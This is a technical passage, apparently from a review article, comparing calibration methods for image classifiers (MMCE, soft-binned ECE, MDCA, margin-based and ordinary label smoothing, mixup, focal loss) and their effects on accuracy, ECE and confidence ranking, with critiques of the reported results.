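ECE is the obvious penalty, but training follows the slope of the loss, and ECE's bins make its slope misleading. Suppose a batch contains a right prediction with confidence 0.75 and a wrong one with confidence 0.79. With 15 equal-width bins, both fall between 0.733 and 0.80. If the wrong prediction's confidence rises past 0.80, it enters the next bin, and ECE jumps from 0.275 to 0.525. The slope just below 0.80 doesn't reflect this jump. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to bin membership, whose slope is zero inside a bin and undefined at the edges.

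Each prediction is also either right or wrong, so correctness provides no useful gradient. The penalties below treat correctness as fixed and adjust only the confidences, although *Meta-Calibration* (2021) describes a version of ECE in which the accuracy term is differentiable too.

### MMCE: comparing predictions in pairs

Kumar, Sarawagi and colleagues (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures For Neural Networks From Kernel Mean Embeddings*, avoid bins altogether. In a batch of $n$ images, let $r_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their maximum mean calibration error, or MMCE, is

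$$\mathrm{MMCE}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(a_i-r_i)(a_j-r_j)\,k(r_i,r_j),\qquad k(r,r')=e^{-|r-r'|/0.4}$$

The factor $k$ is 1 for two equal confidences and shrinks as they move apart, so it groups similar predictions as a bin would, but without edges. For example, if four of five predictions with confidence 0.8 are right, the differences $a_i-r_i$ are 0.2 four times and −0.8 once. These add up to zero, so MMCE is 0. If only three are right, the differences add up to −1 and MMCE is 0.2, the gap between confidence and accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, MMCE is zero only if the confidences are calibrated.

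Their main experiments use a weighted version of the penalty because a network makes fewer mistakes on training images than on test images. This version averages over right and wrong predictions separately, so that each group counts equally. On CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer ResNet, the weighting lowered ECE from 0.032 to 0.012.

But the proof does not apply to the weighted version. If all predictions in a batch have the same confidence $r$ and at least one is right and one wrong, the square of the weighted penalty is $(2r-1)^2$, which is lowest at $r=0.5$ whatever the accuracy. The weighted penalty can therefore make confidence lower than training accuracy, which may offset overconfidence on new images, as focal loss does.

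Kumar and colleagues reported small accuracy gains on CIFAR, and one large gain. Several later studies found losses in accuracy, including *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) and *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025).

| Study | Data | Cross-entropy accuracy | With MMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 94.2% |
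| Kumar and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Karandikar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Karandikar and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 78.7% | 77.2% |
| Hebbalaguppe and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 92.54% | 91.59% |
| *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* | CIFAR-10 | 91.34% | 90.04% |
| *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* | CIFAR-100 | 70.79% | 68.77% |

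The first four rows use Wide ResNet-28-10. The 2.6-point gain on CIFAR-100 probably reflects a weak baseline, since cross-entropy alone reached 78.7% accuracy three years later. Kumar and colleagues also tried a different penalty that lowered ECE only from 0.150 to 0.122, and that network still reached 78.6%.

### Soft bins and soft certainty

Karandikar and colleagues kept the bins but blurred their edges. In soft-binned ECE, or SB-ECE, every prediction belongs partly to every bin. Its share in bin $j$, whose centre is $\xi_j$, is

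$$u_j(r)=\frac{e^{-(r-\xi_j)^2/T}}{\sum_k e^{-(r-\xi_k)^2/T}}$$

A confidence of 0.80 lies on the edge between two of the 15 bins. With $T=0.0001$, half of it goes to each. With $T=0.01$, each of the two gets about a third, and most of the rest goes to the bins next to them. A small change in confidence now causes only a small change in the shares. The rest of the calculation follows ordinary ECE, with $S_j=\sum_i u_j(r_i)$ as the size of bin $j$ and with its accuracy $A_j$ and mean confidence $C_j$ as averages weighted by the shares:

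$$\text{SB-ECE}=\Bigl(\sum_j\frac{S_j}{n}\,|A_j-C_j|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

With unlimited data, a calibrated network has an SB-ECE of zero. The true probabilities then minimise both cross-entropy and the penalty, so they remain optimal when the penalty is added. But the experiments used a variant that compares $A_j$ with each individual confidence instead of the bin's mean confidence. This variant penalises even a perfectly calibrated network, because confidences within a bin differ.

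The soft accuracy-versus-uncertainty loss, S-AvUC, which doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, adapts a loss that Ranganath Krishnan and Omesh Tickoo designed for Bayesian networks. In their loss, a prediction counts as uncertain if the entropy of its probabilities is above a threshold. Training then reduces the number of right but uncertain predictions and wrong but certain ones, relative to the rest. This backfired in ordinary networks because a network could lower the loss by becoming even more confident in a wrong prediction. S-AvUC no longer rewards this, and it replaces the threshold with a smooth curve.

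### When the network fits its training set perfectly

If a network classifies every training image correctly, the calibrated confidence on those images is 1. Cross-entropy already pushes confidence towards 1, and a miscalibration penalty does too. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that MMCE cannot prevent overfitting in this case.

Karandikar and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and measured an ECE of 0.0045 on the training images and 0.069 on the test images. A calibration penalty on the training images would therefore have little to correct. Their remedy, interleaved training, splits the training images into a large part and a small held-out part. Each epoch first trains the network to lower cross-entropy on the large part, then to lower the calibration penalty on the held-out part, where it still makes mistakes.

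On CIFAR-100, interleaved training with S-AvUC lowered ECE from 0.091 to 0.061. These values use a stricter version of ECE than the 0.069 above. Accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.7% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, S-AvUC did not lower ECE. Temperature scaling, which also needs held-out images, lowered the CIFAR-100 network's ECE further, to 0.054.

The alternative is a primary loss that does not drive training confidence to 1. Focal loss left an ECE of 0.092 on the CIFAR-100 training images, so the penalty had a large error to reduce. The focal-loss network was underconfident rather than overconfident, and the soft penalties raised its confidence.

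### The price of calibration on three datasets

Karandikar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on both CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ten times for each combination of losses. They computed ECE with equal-mass bins and the L2 norm, including the square root, so their values are generally higher than L1 values for the same networks.

The last two columns show the accuracy points lost for each 0.01 reduction in ECE. This figure counts a method's whole reduction in ECE when the baseline is plain cross-entropy. When the baseline is temperature-scaled cross-entropy, it counts only the reduction beyond what temperature scaling could achieve without losing accuracy.

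| Data | Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Price against cross-entropy | Price against scaled cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 78.7% | 0.0910 | 0.0536 | | |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy + MMCE | 77.2% | 0.0477 | 0.0406 | 0.35 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal | 78.3% | 0.0466 | 0.0647 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal + SB-ECE | 78.6% | 0.0230 | 0.0516 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
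| CIFAR-100 | Focal + S-AvUC | 78.1% | 0.0157 | 0.0415 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.5% | 0.0559 | 0.0195 | | |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy + MMCE | 95.0% | 0.0155 | 0.0109 | 0.12 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal | 95.0% | 0.0545 | 0.0269 | 3.57 | ECE is higher |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal + SB-ECE | 95.1% | 0.0119 | 0.0208 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Focal + S-AvUC | 94.4% | 0.0158 | 0.0134 | 0.27 | 2.97 |
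| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 75.8% | 0.0381 | 0.0217 | | |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy + MMCE | 75.2% | 0.0312 | 0.0218 | 0.87 | ECE is higher |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy + SB-ECE | 74.7% | 0.0311 | 0.0192 | 1.57 | ECE is higher |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy + S-AvUC | 75.6% | 0.0226 | 0.0202 | 0.13 | ECE is higher |

The case for penalties is strongest on CIFAR-100. Focal loss with S-AvUC lowers accuracy by 0.6 points and ECE by 0.075, which is 0.038 more than temperature scaling removes. Accuracy falls by 0.08 points for each 0.01 of ECE removed, or 0.16 points if we count only the reduction beyond temperature scaling, and both rates are low. The drop in accuracy is about four standard errors over the ten runs, so randomness in training is unlikely to explain it. SB-ECE seems to offer a better tradeoff, since its 0.1-point drop in accuracy is smaller than its standard error and its ECE is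 only 0.007 higher than with S-AvUC.

On CIFAR-10 the best penalty, SB-ECE, lowers accuracy by 0.4 points and improves on the ECE of temperature scaling by less than 0.008. That advantage depends on how the temperature is fitted. When Karandikar and colleagues chose the temperature to minimise SB-ECE instead of NLL, the plain cross-entropy network had an ECE of 0.0116, slightly below the lowest ECE that any retrained network reached without temperature scaling, and its accuracy stayed at 95.5%.

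On ImageNet, no penalty on its own beat temperature scaling. S-AvUC followed by temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.0202, compared with 0.0217 for cross-entropy with temperature scaling. This 0.0015 reduction came with a 0.2-point loss in accuracy, or 1.33 points of accuracy lost for each percentage point of ECE removed.

Temperature scaling raised the ECE of all three focal-loss networks on CIFAR-100, so it needs checking on held-out data before use with such networks.

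The case for penalties is stronger when the test images differ from the training images. On artificially corrupted CIFAR images, the networks trained for calibration generally had lower ECE than networks trained with cross-entropy and then temperature-scaled. Focal loss and MMCE did best on the corrupted images, although SB-ECE and S-AvUC did better on clean ones.

### How firm is "less than 1%"?

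In their abstract, Karandikar and colleagues claim the best ECE of any single network "with less than 1% decrease in accuracy". This holds for the network with the lowest unscaled ECE on each dataset, with accuracy drops of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 points. But two other networks trained with the new penalties each lose 1.1 points compared with cross-entropy alone: focal loss with S-AvUC on CIFAR-10, and cross-entropy with SB-ECE on ImageNet.

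Their rule for choosing which results to report also limits how large an accuracy loss can appear. Of the settings they tried, they reported the one with the lowest ECE among those whose accuracy was within 1% of the most accurate run with the same primary loss. This rule would exclude a setting that improved calibration but lost three points of accuracy, so the 1% figure is partly a result of how they selected settings.

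The same rule can also exaggerate the drop in accuracy. If one setting lowers accuracy by 0.9 points and another leaves it unchanged but has a slightly higher ECE, the rule selects the first. The results include only one setting for each combination of loss functions, so they don't show how much calibration could improve without reducing accuracy.

Larger drops in accuracy do appear in the chart that covers every combination. On CIFAR-10, squared-error loss gave 95.0% accuracy alone and 92.0% with S-AvUC. ECE fell from 0.066 to 0.034, so accuracy dropped about 0.94 points for each 0.01 reduction in ECE. It is unclear how this network passed the 1% rule. It may have been compared only with other settings of the same two losses, all of which may have been inaccurate.

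Some combinations of losses worsened both accuracy and calibration. For example, adding Krishnan and Tickoo's original loss to cross-entropy lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.7% to 76.2% and raised ECE from 0.091 to 0.114.

### MDCA: matching the class averages

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues penalise every class, not only the predicted one. Their Multi-class Difference in Confidence and Accuracy, or MDCA, compares the average probability $p_{ik}$ that the network gives to class $k$ with the share of the batch that belongs to that class:

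$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{MDCA}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ik}-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_{ik}\Bigr|$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is 1 if image $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't require softening any bins, and *h-calibration* describes it as classwise ECE with a single bin. But errors can cancel within a single bin. If a network calls ten cats "dog" and ten dogs "cat", all with confidence 1, the class averages still match and the penalty is zero. A low MDCA therefore doesn't guarantee a low ECE, so the penalty's benefit has to be shown by experiment.

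With a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, adding the MDCA penalty to cross-entropy lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.043 to 0.017 and accuracy from 92.54% to 91.85%. Adding it to focal loss changed ECE only from 0.010 to 0.009, while accuracy rose from 92.52% to 92.82%. The 0.30-point gain is within the noise of a 10,000-image test set, and the 0.69-point loss is nearly two standard errors, so these results are weak evidence that MDCA either helps or hurts accuracy. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues conclude that MDCA does not sacrifice accuracy, but their main comparison of test errors leaves out plain cross-entropy.

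"A Stitch in Time Saves Nine" recommends focal loss with MDCA and reports that it beats other methods even when those also use post-hoc calibration. But for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the paper's results show a higher classwise calibration error for the recommended combination (0.00160) than for cross-entropy with temperature scaling (0.00149).

### Margin-based label smoothing

A penalty can also act on the logits without looking at whether predictions are right. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, penalise the gap between the largest logit and each of the others, but only where the gap exceeds a margin $m$:

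$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\sum_k\max\bigl(0,\;\max_j z_j-z_k-m\bigr)$$

They call the method margin-based label smoothing because label smoothing behaves roughly like the same penalty with $m=0$. On CIFAR-10 they use $m=6$. If all nine gaps equal 6, confidence is 0.978, so the penalty mainly discourages confidence above that level. Unlike MMCE or SB-ECE, it still penalizes high confidence when the network classifies every training image correctly.

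| Data | Network | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, margin | ECE, cross-entropy | After temperature scaling | ECE, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 65.02% | 64.74% | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 65.62% | 65.81% | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 200 bird species | ResNet-101 | 73.09% | 74.56% | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Convolutional | 67.01% | 67.89% | 0.228 | 0.030 | 0.054 |

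None of these accuracy differences is clearly larger than test-set noise, and three of the four are gains. On CIFAR-10, the margin networks reached 95.25% and 95.13%, which Liu and colleagues describe as on a par with cross-entropy. The margin networks' ECE was 0.012 and 0.014, compared with 0.023 and 0.025 for temperature-scaled cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues write that their unscaled networks beat scaled cross-entropy in every case, but this is not true in the last two rows of the table.

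The method did less well in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026). With a Wide ResNet, its ECE was 0.028 on CIFAR-10 and 0.075 on CIFAR-100. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, it was only 0.024, so the right penalty strength may depend on the network as well as the data.

### Turning up the weight

The weight $\beta$ controls the balance between accuracy and calibration. With the penalty alone, a network could keep MMCE or MDCA low by predicting the class frequencies for every input, so accuracy must fall at some point as $\beta$ increases.

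Kumar and colleagues varied the weight of MMCE and found that ECE changed gradually, with a broad flat minimum. They say accuracy changed little but give no figures. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues varied the weight of MDCA from 0.25 to 50, using focal loss on a dataset of house numbers. Calibration was best near a weight of 1. At higher weights, both accuracy and calibration got worse.

Liu and colleagues published figures for their penalty without a margin, using a 50-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet:

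| Weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.02% | 65.15% | 65.43% | 65.14% | 66.02% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.145 | 0.219 |

The weight on the calibration penalty affects calibration but hardly changes accuracy. A small weight improves calibration, while a large one makes it far worse than having no penalty. This is probably because the penalty shrinks the gaps between logits without changing which logit is largest, much as a high temperature does.

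Most calibration penalties have settings besides their weight. *ESD* (2023) notes that MMCE also needs a kernel width, SB-ECE needs a number of bins and a softening parameter, and S-AvUC needs an entropy threshold and a softening parameter. The penalty it proposes, the expected squared difference between confidence and accuracy, needs a weight but none of these extra settings.

### Choosing the setting by NLL

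The reported drop in accuracy also depends on how researchers choose the penalty's weight. Karandikar and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest ECE within an accuracy limit, while Hebbalaguppe and colleagues chose the network that was most accurate on the validation images. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, tuned every method by validation NLL. They warn that strong smoothing can lower ECE while making accuracy and NLL worse, and selecting by NLL helps avoid such settings.

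Their own penalty, NeSCal, starts after a warm-up period by linking each training image to its ten nearest neighbours in the network's internal features. It then penalises differences between the probabilities the network predicts for linked images, with a weight that shrinks during the rest of training.

NeSCal improved NLL over cross-entropy in all eleven of Horowitz and Gal's main settings, which cover images, text and tables, and raised accuracy in nine. Its weakest result was ECE before temperature scaling because, according to their analysis, smoothing can reduce errors that differ between neighbours but cannot remove overconfidence that they share. Temperature scaling can correct much of this overconfidence. After scaling, NeSCal had the lowest NLL of all the training methods compared, including MMCE, MDCA, S-AvUC and margin-based label smoothing, in seven of the eight image and tabular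 settings.

Other recent work still tries to improve the balance between accuracy and calibration. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez and Olenyi, 2026) adds an extra "unknown" class whose probability feeds into the loss, and reports a better balance on four datasets. NeSCal's results suggest that a penalty can often raise accuracy when temperature scaling handles the general overconfidence, though Horowitz and Gal looked for consistency across settings and did not test each gain for statistical significance.

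## Label smoothing and mixup: accuracy kept, confidence ranking weakened

Unlike most of the penalties in the previous section, label smoothing, entropy regularisation and mixup don't measure miscalibration during training. Researchers introduced them to reduce overfitting and only later became interested in their effect on calibration. In 2019, Rafael Müller and others reported that label smoothing improves calibration, and Sunil Thulasidasan and others reported the same for mixup.

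### How the three methods lower confidence

Normally the training target gives 1 to the true class and 0 to every other class. Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the target and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde y_k=(1-\alpha)\,y_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the target for an image of the first class is

$$(0.91,\;0.01,\;0.01,\;0.01,\;0.01,\;0.01,\;0.01,\;0.01,\;0.01,\;0.01)$$

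With the original target, cross-entropy keeps falling as the true class's logit moves away from the others, so confidence approaches 1. With the smoothed target, the loss is lowest when the network's outputs match the target's ten probabilities. At that point, the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5, and any larger gap raises the loss. Unlike a miscalibration penalty, the smoothed target limits confidence even when the network classifies every training image correctly.

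As with focal loss, a weakness of label smoothing is that the true probabilities no longer minimise the loss. For the earlier group of similar images, 81% cats and 19% dogs, the loss is lowest when the model outputs 0.739 for cat and 0.181 for dog, so cat still ranks first.

Entropy regularisation, which Gabriel Pereyra and others proposed in 2017, keeps the original target and subtracts a multiple of the predictions' entropy from the loss:

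$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}-\beta H(\hat p)$$

This also limits confidence, but often only loosely. With ten classes and $\beta=0.1$, the loss on a training image is lowest at a confidence of about 0.9996.

Mixup, from Hongyi Zhang and others in 2018, blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

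For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a confidence of 0.7. Each time it blends images, mixup draws the mixing proportion $\lambda$ from a Beta($\varepsilon,\varepsilon$) distribution. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, a common setting on CIFAR, about two-thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image. A larger $\varepsilon$ gives more even blends and lower confidence.

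### Accuracy and ECE on five datasets

Singh and colleagues compared these three methods and focal loss with plain cross-entropy. They trained VGG-16 (an older convolutional network without shortcut connections), ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on both CIFAR datasets. They also trained one network each on STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes), CUB-200 (200 bird species) and ImageNet. The results are averages over three runs, except on ImageNet. Each table cell gives accuracy, or the change in accuracy, followed by ECE.

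| Data | Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Entropy regularisation | Mixup | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.74%, 0.048 | +0.37, 0.039 | +0.12, 0.043 | +0.25, 0.038 | −0.11, 0.035 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 95.55%, 0.028 | −0.16, 0.028 | −0.08, 0.022 | +0.26, 0.037 | −0.50, 0.017 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 79.57%, 0.085 | −0.83, 0.082 | −0.48, 0.061 | +0.49, 0.036 | −0.57, 0.031 |
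| STL-10 | VGG-16 | 84.09%, 0.096 | +0.01, 0.064 | −0.55, 0.087 | +0.82, 0.037 | −0.94, 0.069 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-50 | 81.48%, 0.067 | −0.26, 0.044 | −0.34, 0.040 | +1.19, 0.070 | −0.85, 0.042 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 75.83%, 0.034 | +0.18, 0.059 | +0.02, 0.020 | +0.89, 0.018 | −1.42, 0.082 |

Mixup raised accuracy in every row. The CIFAR-10 gains are close to test-set noise, but the ImageNet gain is more than three standard errors. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also reports gains, of 0.14 to 0.80 points on three CIFAR-10 networks. *Adaptive confidence calibration* (Pearce, 2021) reports gains of 0.33 to 1.76 points on four combinations of CIFAR dataset and network. Mixup probably raises accuracy because it supplies new training images as well as softer labels.

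Label smoothing raises accuracy in some cases and lowers it in others, with an average change of about −0.1 points. One of its better results is VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 93.74% to 94.11% and ECE fell from 0.0480 to 0.0386. With ResNet-50 on the same data, ECE rose from 0.027 to 0.038. Even the VGG-16 improvement in ECE is not consistent across papers. *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement*, a shorter companion paper by Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2021), reports that label smoothing raised ECE from 0.054 to 0.074 for the same architecture and dataset.

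Focal loss did worst on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 75.83% to 74.41% and ECE rose from 0.0337 to 0.0821. The drop in accuracy is about five standard errors and close to the drops Ghosh and colleagues measured on ImageNet. Plain cross-entropy reached only about 78% accuracy on the ImageNet training images, compared with over 99% on CIFAR, so there was little overconfidence for focal loss to remove.

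Tests on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of images collected in the same way as the original test set, support this explanation. All the networks were about 12 to 13 points less accurate on the newer images. The cross-entropy network's ECE rose to 0.081, but the focal-loss network's fell to 0.048 and the label-smoothing network's fell from 0.059 to 0.036. We would expect these decreases if those two networks had been underconfident on the original images.

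### What happens to the ranking

These methods lower the confidence AUROC, the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than an incorrect one, much more than they lower accuracy. The next table shows the AUROC in percent for all nine combinations of dataset and network that Singh and colleagues tested.

| Data | Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Entropy regularisation | Mixup | Focal loss |
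|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 90.90 | 75.96 | 88.28 | 84.38 | 84.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 93.80 | 73.46 | 93.64 | 90.10 | 92.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 92.12 | 73.56 | 92.83 | 88.98 | 91.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 84.97 | 82.57 | 84.21 | 83.63 | 83.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 85.69 | 81.96 | 85.41 | 85.78 | 85.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 87.07 | 81.36 | 86.78 | 85.80 | 86.59 |
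| STL-10 | VGG-16 | 87.16 | 85.93 | 87.09 | 86.19 | 85.87 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-50 | 87.00 | 86.14 | 86.26 | 85.22 | 85.61 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 86.78 | 85.14 | 86.41 | 86.45 | 85.17 |

Label smoothing lowered the AUROC in all nine rows, by 15 to 20 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 to 6 points elsewhere. Mixup lowered it in eight. Entropy regularisation hardly changed it in most rows, and Singh and colleagues suspect their setting was weak. They attribute the differences between datasets to overfitting. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because their networks fitted CIFAR-100 almost as completely as CIFAR-10 but lost far less AUROC on it.

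For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, label smoothing gave 37 more right answers per 10,000 images than cross-entropy. But a wrong prediction had, on average, higher confidence than about 2,260 right ones with label smoothing, compared with about 850 with cross-entropy. Someone who checks or rejects predictions from the lowest confidence upwards would therefore go through far more right answers before reaching a typical mistake. Choosing a new cut-off does not help, because the order of the predictions is worse.

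The Brier score does not reveal the problem either. For this network it improved from 0.109 to 0.105.

Selective classification means answering only when confidence is high enough. It is measured by coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Averaging risk over all levels of coverage gives a single score, where lower is better. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured scores of 0.0048 for cross-entropy and 0.0172 for label smoothing, although accuracy was 95.91% and 95.92%, respectively.

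How much the weaker ranking matters depends on the confidence cut-off. At a cut-off that accepts 95% of correct predictions, the same Wide ResNet also accepts 30.2% of wrong predictions when trained with cross-entropy, 34.8% with label smoothing and 29.7% with mixup. Mixup did slightly better than cross-entropy on this measure in all three of Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, despite its lower AUROC. So the damage is mostly among the confident predictions, and someone who rejects only the least confident few per cent may not notice it.

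Mixup's extra accuracy can make up for its weaker ranking. On CIFAR-100, mixup's average risk was lower than cross-entropy's for a ResNet-110 and a DenseNet, and practically the same for a Wide ResNet. Label smoothing had a higher average risk than cross-entropy on all three.

The pattern also appears in ConvMixer, a newer architecture. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 92.0% with cross-entropy, 90.3% with mixup and 86.0% with label smoothing. The pattern also holds on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, where Singh and colleagues' label-smoothed VGG-16 was better calibrated than the cross-entropy one (0.068 against 0.113) and slightly more accurate, but had a lower AUROC (77.4% against 86.2%).

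### A formula linking ECE to AUROC

Singh and colleagues also derive a formula that connects the two measures. They start from the case in which a network is overconfident in every bin, so that ECE equals mean confidence $\bar C$ minus accuracy $A$. Then they replace the accuracy with an expression that contains the AUROC, $r$, and the share of right predictions, $\pi$:

$$A=\pi(1-\pi)(2r-1)+\tfrac12$$

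The result is

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\bar C-2\pi(1-\pi)\,r-\frac{\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2}{2}$$

They conclude that there are two ways to lower ECE, namely reducing confidence and improving the ranking.

The expression for $A$ comes from research on two-class decisions, and Singh and colleagues cite Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, for it. The proof in *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that it is an average accuracy. Each example's score is used in turn as the cut-off, with examples on one side labelled positive and those on the other negative, and the accuracy of these labels is averaged over all the cut-offs.

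Here the "positive" cases are the network's correct predictions, so the expression gives the accuracy of guessing which predictions are correct by applying a random confidence cut-off. The network's own accuracy is a different quantity, which the formula includes as $\pi$.

For the cross-entropy VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, $\pi=0.937$ and $r=0.909$, so the expression gives 0.548 instead of the actual accuracy of 0.937. If the network was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 0.985, and the final formula gives an ECE of 0.44, about nine times the measured 0.048. The expression cannot exceed 0.75, because $\pi(1-\pi)$ is at most ¼. For any given AUROC of at least 0.5, the expression equals the network's accuracy at only one value, between 50% and 71%.

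The first step, which computes ECE as mean confidence minus accuracy, still holds, but it doesn't depend on how confidence ranks correct predictions against wrong ones. In the worked example near the start, 48 of 50 predictions were right at confidence 0.99 and 32 of 50 at 0.90. If those counts were 49 and 31, AUROC would rise from 0.75 to 0.78 while ECE would stay at 0.145.

Methods that train for a better ranking often lower ECE, which the formula was meant to explain. For example, correctness ranking loss pushes confidence higher on images that the network has classified correctly more often during training. In the companion paper, it cut a VGG-16's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.054 to 0.019, but accuracy and AUROC each rose by only 0.09 points. Under the formula, those two changes would raise ECE by about 0.0005 if mean confidence stayed fixed. The method therefore most likely lowered average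 confidence, as the others did.

### Why label smoothing weakens the ranking

Singh and colleagues suggest that lowering all confidences crowds right and wrong predictions together. Lower confidence cannot be the full explanation, because temperature scaling also lowers it. On six combinations of CIFAR dataset and network, Zhu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on held-out images reduced the AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and one fitted on the test images slightly raised it. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC much more, by 9 to 10 points, on their CIFAR-10 networks.

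A better explanation comes from Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. They compare how strongly the two losses push on each logit. Write $q_k$ for the true probability of class $k$ given the image. The gradient of label smoothing minus the gradient of cross-entropy, for logit $k$, is

$$\alpha\left(q_k-\frac1K\right)$$

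The more likely a prediction is to be right, the harder label smoothing pushes its top logit down during training. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the extra downward push is 0.085 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being right and 0.04 for one with a 50% chance. At a 5% chance, label smoothing pushes the top logit up slightly. As a result, if two predictions start with equal confidence, the one more likely to be right ends up with lower confidence.

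A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly on every image would still rank its predictions correctly by confidence, because smoothing shrinks all the true probabilities by the same rule. Real networks fit some kinds of image much worse than others, and on those images they can make wrong predictions with high confidence.

Xia and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, varying only the smoothing strength $\alpha$. They left out mixup and similar augmentations because these also change the labels. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at full coverage, but the advantage soon disappeared as coverage fell. To keep the error rate among accepted images to 1%, every label-smoothed network had to reject nearly all images.

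They then mixed the 40,000 ImageNet test images with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident tenth of the predictions. The networks had not trained on the sketches.

| Smoothing strength | ResNet-50: errors in 9,088 accepted | Of these, on sketches | Vision transformer: errors | Of these, on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 74 | 125 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 470 | 296 | 260 | 102 |
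| 0.2 | 774 | 549 | 357 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 905 | 647 | 548 | 294 |

Errors increased with smoothing strength, most steeply on the unfamiliar sketches, as the explanation predicts. Smoothing did the same harm to a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where it didn't improve accuracy either, and to a recurrent network on film reviews. The harm was milder on two small tabular datasets, which Xia and colleagues think the networks fitted more evenly.

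### Restoring the ranking after training

Label smoothing leaves a trace that can help undo the harm. Among a label-smoothed network's predictions with the same confidence, Xia and colleagues found that the wrong ones tend to have a higher top logit. Logit normalisation, a method that Luís Felipe Cattelan and Danilo Silva studied in 2024, makes use of this difference. It replaces confidence with the score

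$$s=\frac{\max_k z_k}{\bigl(\sum_k|z_k|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}$$

Logits of 5, 1 and 1 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 6, 2 and 2. With $p=2$, however, the score is 0.96 for the first list and 0.90 for the second, so the prediction with the higher top logit ranks lower. Xia and colleagues also subtract the mean logit first, but it was close to zero in their networks. They choose $p$ on held-out images.

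Normalisation brought the label-smoothed networks close to the cross-entropy networks in selective classification. It didn't affect their accuracy because it doesn't change the predicted class. It did little for the cross-entropy networks, where right and wrong predictions of equal confidence have similar top logits. The normalised score is useful for ranking predictions but isn't a probability, so anyone who also needs calibrated confidence has to fit a further correction.

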